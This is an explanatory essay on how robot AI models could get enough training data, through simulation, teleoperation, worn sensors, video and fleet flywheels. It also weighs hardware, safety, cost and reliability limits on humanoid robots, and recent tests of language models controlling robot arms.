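*MolmoB0T* puts the cost of simulated data at $2 to $5 an hour, so 876 million hours would cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. But the simulator can produce only some kinds of data. The researchers used only rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, and they say cloth, rope, food and tight insertions remain open problems. They also think a robot may need data from the place where it will work, including data on its own failures, before it is reliable.

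Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, shares Krishna's optimism about simulation. He argues that a model that has adapted to enough simulated worlds and robot bodies will also adapt to real ones. Skild's S1, released in August 2026, was impressively good at learning new tasks from people, but that is a different skill from moving unaided from simulation to the real world. Most of the experts interviewed for the Understanding AI article were less hopeful about simulation.

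### Recording people

Teleoperation avoids the sim-to-real gap because the robot, the objects and the friction are all real. It also records the exact position of every joint alongside the video. In China, the reporter for Understanding AI watched men in virtual reality headsets control humanoid robots as they opened fridges, swept up rubbish and moved pillows. But collecting more data this way requires proportionally more people and robots.

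Investors are paying for robot training data anyway. Generalist AI raised $400 million and relies on large numbers of people to supply its data, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* XDOF, whose staff helped write the ABC-130K paper, raised $70 million to collect robot data for other companies, according to Powered by AI.

Gloves and exoskeletons let workers collect training data without a robot. A worker does an ordinary chore while wearing equipment that records hand movements and restricts them to those a robot could make. Sunday, a startup that makes home robots, pays people to wear gloves and a camera hat, then converts their hand motions into robot actions. Sacra's *Sunday predeployment data strategy* points out that this lowers hardware costs and avoids putting remotely operated robots in people's homes. A person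 wearing gloves can also work at normal speed. But each hour of data still takes at least an hour of somebody's time, and the conversion can introduce errors.

The cheapest equipment is a camera on a worker's head, which records egocentric video. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their baseball caps, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, thinks this kind of video will become the main source of robot data. In an April 2026 talk summarised by the software vendor Daft, he said the field could easily have 10 million hours of it within a year, and that teleoperation would become negligible within a year or two.

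Ten million hours would be about 2,800 times the size of ABC-130K but only 1% of Goldberg's target. YouTube is much larger, with about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's estimate. But video contains no motor commands and doesn't record how hard a person squeezed. Software can follow a hand approximately, but Goldberg says researchers won't be able to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. A robot may also have a two-fingered gripper instead of a hand.

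### Pooling data from different robots

Laboratories can also get more data by combining what they already have, as Google and its partners did for RT-X. Their shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds 1.4 million recordings from 22 types of robot, but these total only about 2,000 hours. Allshire and colleagues also find the collection hard to use because its quality varies widely and its labels for instructions and movements are unreliable.

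Newer efforts clean the data first. *MM-ABC* (2026), which presents a model for robots that move around while using their arms, combines 5,166 cleaned hours from 12 datasets and 17 types of robot. That is more than ABC-130K alone, but pooling can't go much further without new recordings. Open X-Embodiment, ABC-130K and two other well-known public collections, DROID and AgiBot World, total about 8,900 hours, almost exactly one of Goldberg's years, before subtracting any overlap.

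### Robots that learn on the job

Robots that do useful work could cover the cost of collecting their own training data. Their recordings would improve the model, a better model would help sell more robots, and those robots would make more recordings. Developers call this loop a data flywheel. In one year, 100,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data. The shortage could therefore end suddenly once robots were good enough to sell in large numbers, though much of the data would be repetitive.

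Pathak told Understanding AI that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem". No one will deploy robots until they are somewhat useful, and making them useful takes a lot of data. A company first has to find another source of data that it can scale up.

Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job and using conventional engineering to make the robot reliable enough to sell. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. That is about 54 times as much data as ABC-130K contains, if Goldberg counts years the same way. Each machine still drops a package a few times an hour, and people help when it gets stuck.

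The work also exposed a gap in the laboratory's testing. Goldberg told The Investor's Podcast that his team had tried toys, visitors' car keys and strange printed shapes, but had never thought much about bags, which are extremely common in shipping. A suction cup on a fold in a bag loses its grip as the fold opens. Data from customers' warehouses helped Ambi deal with this and later build a machine that stacks boxes. Stacking is a new skill, but cooking and plumbing are still very different from 22 years of sorting.

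Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects the flywheel to start soon for general-purpose robots. His median estimate for robots that run a household without help is 2030, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Goldberg said in 2025 that humanoid surgeons and butlers wouldn't arrive within ten years. Both have companies that would benefit if they were right. But deployment could begin before either forecast comes true. Julian describes a more modest goal, in which a business collects data on one job for a week to a month and then has a robot that does it reliably.

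### Will video replace other robot data?

Fan's confidence in video rests partly on DreamZero, a model that Nvidia announced in February 2026. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) begins by describing how VLAs struggle with new movements. RT-2 could carry a can to an unfamiliar target because it had already learned the movement. But a VLA fails at untying a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated it, because text and still pictures contain little information about how to move.

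DreamZero started as a video generator that had learned from a vast number of ordinary clips. Nvidia trained it further to predict the next stretch of video and the robot's actions together. In simplified form, the probability it learns splits into two parts:

P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | past, video)

The first part is predicting what should happen next, and any video of someone doing a task can help with that. The second is working out which motor commands would turn the present scene into the predicted one. That part needs recordings from robots, but the model doesn't have to learn a separate set of commands for every task.

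Trained on about 500 hours of real robot data, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new places. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of another robot, improved its results on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42%. This is a relative gain, so a robot that had got 40% of the way through a task would now get about 57% of the way. When the Allen Institute tested picking up objects in its simulator, DreamZero succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 18% for π0.5. That supports Nvidia's claim about VLAs, but MolmoBot, which had trained in that simulator, scored 94%.

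The results show that video can help models learn more from scarce robot data, but not that it can replace that data, since DreamZero still needed hundreds of hours of teleoperation. Ye and colleagues also found that the model learned more from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repeated tasks. If that holds generally, the number of hours recorded is a poor measure of how close the field is to having enough data.

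Levine thinks the choice between VLAs and world models matters less than Fan suggests. In an April 2026 interview, he said that someone planning a trip from San Francisco to New York imagines finding the car keys and boarding a plane but doesn't picture the exact seat. Plans become more abstract as they reach further ahead, so a capable robot will need words for some purposes and images for others. Lee writes in Understanding AI that it is too early to know which design will win, but he suspects Levine is right that it will be a hybrid. It could be a VLA with a world model inside, like π0.7, or a video model that uses a language model for reasoning.

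### Waymo, Tesla and the value of more demonstrations

Fan said in the April talk that people who drive a Tesla or ride in a Waymo contribute to "the biggest physical data flywheel", and that robotics needs an equivalent. Lee's main objection, in Understanding AI, is that Waymo doesn't collect data from customers' own cars, yet it was far ahead of Tesla in robotaxis when he wrote, around September 2026. He argues that human demonstrations bring a system to a certain level, after which it has to learn from trial and error. Waymo spent a decade doing this, over tens of millions of miles with safety drivers on board.

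The comparison between Waymo and Tesla is good evidence that the company with the most demonstrations doesn't automatically win. It isn't evidence against data flywheels in general, because Waymo has one too. The Robot Report quotes Goldberg saying that Waymo's robotaxis collect data every day, and the cars improve as a result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data. Waymo's cars use lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and Goldberg thinks Tesla's refusal to use it has held Tesla back. Waymo also combines learned models with conventional engineering, and has remote staff who advise a car when it gets stuck.

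Driving is also an easier problem, because a car has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them. Tesla's recordings can include how the driver used the wheel and pedals, in the same kind of car that the software will control. Egocentric video has no such record of control inputs, and it shows a human body rather than the robot's. If Tesla's much better demonstrations were not enough to put it ahead, head-camera footage is unlikely to be enough for robots.

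But Tesla already had far more demonstrations than it needed for basic driving, while robots don't yet have enough for most household work. More recordings, including video, could improve robots a lot before they reach the point where Lee expects practice to matter more. That practice will be slow at first, because a person has to watch the robot, step in when it goes wrong and put everything back for the next attempt.

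## Whether hardware and reliability will hold humanoid robots back

Even with unlimited training data, a robot could still break a finger, run out of power or fall on someone. Lee has written little about these problems. His Robot Week article in Understanding AI is about models, and he mentions hardware mainly because Google's robots lacked the computing power to run PaLM-E on board. Kai Williams has written more about hardware, in the second Robot Week article and in a newsletter called Understanding Robots. The best-known sceptic about humanoids is Rodney Brooks, who has built and sold robots for decades.

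The computing problem is easing, though robots' bodies are harder to improve. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, Multiverse Computing has shrunk π0.5 by 60%, so it runs on a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model scored 30.8% on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces, compared with 20.5% for the original.

### Hands and touch

A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate ways its joints can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but none comes close to combining a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but these can't withstand heavy use.

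Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off". In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) quotes the magazine's conclusion that a hand of human size and shape will be very fragile, very expensive or both. For now, the magazine says, such hands are good only for research and demonstrations.

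Factory robots mostly grip objects with suction cups or a parallel jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart. That design dates from the mid-1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry.

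To show how much people rely on touch, Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles and takes four times as long. But she had learned the task with feeling in her fingers, and a commenter on the essay argued that a machine could learn it from other inputs. Brooks gave a better example in reply to another reader: reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and recognising the objects there by feel, which an ordinary camera on the robot's head would not help with.

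People also sense force in their muscles and tendons. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, who set the Humanoid Olympics tasks, on the limits of controlling robots remotely to record demonstrations. Operators get no force feedback at the wrists and no sense of touch, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and work to a precision of about one to three centimetres. They can still fold a towel within these limits, which may help explain why laundry appears so often in demonstration videos. Tightening a bolt in a confined space, one of Newman's examples, leaves much less room for error.

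### Falls and the people nearby

People walk on springy legs that store energy in the tendons and reuse it at the next step, but most humanoid robots are stiff. Brooks explains that when a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors pump in a lot of energy to correct it, and the legs normally release the excess by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls anyway, its legs are moving fast through the air and can badly injure anyone they hit.

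Small humanoids are a poor guide to this danger. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks concludes that it needs eight times the energy, which is probably too low. The larger robot also falls from twice the height and, at the same acceleration, pushes its limbs over twice the distance, so the energy is about 16 times as great.

Brooks advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot. Safety rules already keep people away from most industrial robots, according to Deccan Herald. A commenter on the essay, who appears to work for Agility Robotics, replied that regulators accept this kind of separation for robots in general. The commenter conservatively estimated that a humanoid could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial workplace in 24 months, or around late 2027.

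An enclosure is no use in a home. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids in a care home in 2036, handing coffee to frail residents and bringing water for their pills. Panellists at Stanford observed that an action's safety depends on the object, the place, who is nearby and what would happen if the action failed. A bath that is comfortable for one resident could scald another. A general-purpose robot is therefore much harder to certify than a machine that always does the same thing behind a fence.

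### Batteries, wear and cost

A robot that worked for four hours and then charged for two would be available two-thirds of the time, so a business would need three robots to cover two jobs around the clock. Scientific American reports that the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, avoids the wait by changing its own battery. The owner has to buy spare batteries, but they are cheaper than a spare robot.

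Tesla's target price for its Optimus humanoid is under $20,000, according to Sacra's *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*. If a $20,000 robot lasted 8,000 working hours, it would cost $2.50 an hour. But on almost all of Holson's tasks, Physical Intelligence's robots took four to ten times as long as a person. At those speeds, the robot would cost $10 to $25 for the work a person does in an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it lasted only 4,000 hours, that cost would double.

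A robot's slowness matters less when nobody is waiting for it to finish. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that robots can work day and night. A robot working at a third of human speed would do as much in 24 hours as a person does in an eight-hour shift, but at a tenth of human speed it would do 2.4 hours' worth.

### How reliable a robot has to be

Suppose a chore has 20 steps, and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If any error ruins the chore, the robot has about an 82% chance of finishing it (0.99^20). The table shows how much a customer would gain if the robot did ten such chores a day and became more reliable at each step.

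| Success at each step | Chores finished | Failed chores |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | Nearly two a day |
| 99.9% | 98% | One every five days |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | One every 50 days |

A robot can also improve its results by recovering from mistakes. If it noticed and corrected nine errors out of ten, 99% accuracy would be as good as 99.9%. Another option is for a remote operator to step in when the robot fails. Suppose each chore takes the robot 20 minutes and each rescue takes the operator five. At an 82% success rate, one operator could in principle look after about 22 robots. If the failures were harmless, a company could sell that service long before its robots were reliable enough to work alone.

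A vendor writing in RoboticsTomorrow (2026) calculated that a robot performing 300 actions an hour needs 99.9995% confidence in the safety of each one to get through a month without an incident. That figure is too low. A robot working nonstop would perform 216,000 actions in 30 days, so it would average about one incident a month and have only about a one-in-three chance of avoiding any. For a 99% chance, no more than about one action in 21 million could be unsafe. A model doesn't have to achieve this alone, since low weight, low speed or a fence can make an error harmless. But low weight and low speed also make a robot less useful, and a fence keeps it away from people.

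Brooks says new robot technology takes at least ten years to reach 99.9% reliability and another ten for each further nine, so robots descended from RT-2 would reach 99.99% in 2043 at the earliest. This ten-year rule comes from long experience of selling robots, but most of that experience predates robots that can learn from the mistakes of a whole fleet. The rule is more useful as a warning about how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product than as a forecast.

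### Brooks's argument about learning from video

In the month Brooks published his essay, Figure announced that it would train its humanoids on video of people doing everyday things. Tesla had shifted towards a similar method, in which workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks thinks that video alone can't teach dexterity. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that, within decades, humanoids will replace manual workers by doing their jobs just as well and more cheaply.

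The companies base their hopes on the success of end-to-end learning, in which a model learns to go from input to output without engineers programming the stages in between. Brooks replies that in speech, images and text, engineers first put the input into a suitable form. Speech systems divide sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems used a structure inspired by the visual cortex of animals, and language models receive text as tokens. People have long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and writing, but have no comparable technology for touch. Engineers therefore don't know what input a model of touch should receive, and video contains almost no information about touch.

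One reader objected that sceptics had made a similar argument about language. They thought a machine could never master it without experience of the things words refer to, and chatbots proved them wrong. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him. But text contains the words a chatbot has to produce, whereas video doesn't contain the forces a robot has to apply.

Brooks also claims that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to go directly from sensor readings to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This criticism applies less to newer models such as π0.5, which works out its next step in words before it moves.

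The essay cites Holson's tasks as examples of what robots couldn't do. Physical Intelligence's partial success with them makes the broader pessimism about dexterity less convincing, but it doesn't refute Brooks's argument about video, because the company's robots learned from remote-controlled demonstrations. In the comments, Brooks limited that argument to ordinary colour cameras, not other sensors. It therefore wouldn't apply to robots that also have touch sensors, if companies can build ones that last.

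### Wheels, legs and the case for a human shape

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, argues that the alternative to millions of specialised machines is "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Homes and factories already suit people, so a human-shaped robot could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Figure adds that its robots see and move much as people do, which should make it easier for them to learn from videos of people.

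Most of these advantages come from having arms at a useful height and don't require legs. Newman points out that a wheeled robot is less likely to fall and can carry more weight, so strength and endurance are less of a problem. But it can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard, so wheels suit warehouses better than family homes.

Brooks expects that within 15 years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but that they will have wheels, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups instead of hands. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, reaches a similar conclusion in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*. She thinks specialised robots are more likely to take on work in factories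 and everyday life for now, because humanoids are so complex.

### Is intelligence the real bottleneck?

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence disagree with the emphasis on robots' bodies. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, they say that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back.

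If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely but the robot can't do it alone, its hardware is good enough for the job and its software isn't. Physical Intelligence's operators could turn a sock inside out through the robot, so its hardware was capable of the task. But their recordings averaged nearly three minutes a sock, while a person using their own hands needs a few seconds. The robot was this slow under human control partly because of its body and partly because the operator couldn't feel what it was touching. Better software could make such a robot far more reliable without making it as quick as a person.

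General-purpose AI has recently provided stronger evidence for the company's view. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, released that September, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five iterations, the results were "astonishingly good". The arm was ordinary, so the improvement came from the model.

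*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a more systematic test by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. The team had to adjust for the model's slow responses, and each attempt cost about $5, the same as 15 minutes' pay at $20 an hour.

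These results suggest that progress in chatbots and coding agents can carry over to robots faster than Brooks's ten-year rule implies. But painting and choosing objects need little force, and an arm fixed in place can't fall on anyone. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Physical Intelligence's Sergey Levine also discussed the need to produce much more hardware and China's advantage in making it. Intelligence may well be the main bottleneck for a robot in a laboratory, but hands, safety and production may become more important as the software improves.

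### Demonstrations and paid work in late 2026

Hundreds of humanoids boxed, made lattes and did laundry in demonstrations at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist and self-described sceptic, wrote in *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the scale of the show was hard to dismiss. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at Sequoia, told a conference covered by Fortune (2025) that with robots "what looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard". A backflip, like walking, involves little besides the robot's own body and the floor.

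Newman warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties, and that editing can hide slow movement. Public competitions such as the World Humanoid Robot Games leave less room for this, and Newman has seen both impressive feats and spectacular failures in videos from them. Figure's published videos show its robots folding laundry, but in *Inside Figure AI's Bold Bet on Humanoid Robots*, Perrigo (2025) describes watching in person as one struggled to load laundry.

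The jobs that humanoids do for businesses are much narrower. Scientific American reports that Agility's Digit carries containers in warehouses, Figure's robots work on assembly lines, and UBTECH's lift and carry loads on production lines. Customers use Unitree's humanoids mostly for research and demonstrations. Agility now trades on the Nasdaq. AIAIAI.FYI reported in December 2026 that Digit would take part in a paid 18-month trial of aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base.

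Production of humanoid robots is growing faster than the range of jobs they do. Robotics Insider, a trade newsletter, gives a figure of 15,000 robots for the Chinese maker AgiBot and reports that China is speeding up production and deployment. Tesla's target for 2026 was 50,000 to 100,000 Optimus robots, according to Sacra, which also describes the humanoid industry's revenue as small relative to the companies' valuations. The top of Tesla's range for the year would equal only one month's output in the car-factory example from *AI 2027*.

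Unit counts mainly measure manufacturing and demand. A company could build 100,000 humanoids and sell them to laboratories, showrooms and its own factories without any advance in AI. Unit counts also don't measure how many hours the robots work or how often a person takes over by remote control. A low sales figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI is progressing slowly, because a capable robot may still be too dangerous or too expensive to sell.

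We can learn more about AI from the Astra tests because they changed the model and kept the robot the same. A similar test of humanoids would use successive models to control the same robot on the same unfamiliar chores. The testers would publish every attempt, including how long it took and when a person stepped in.
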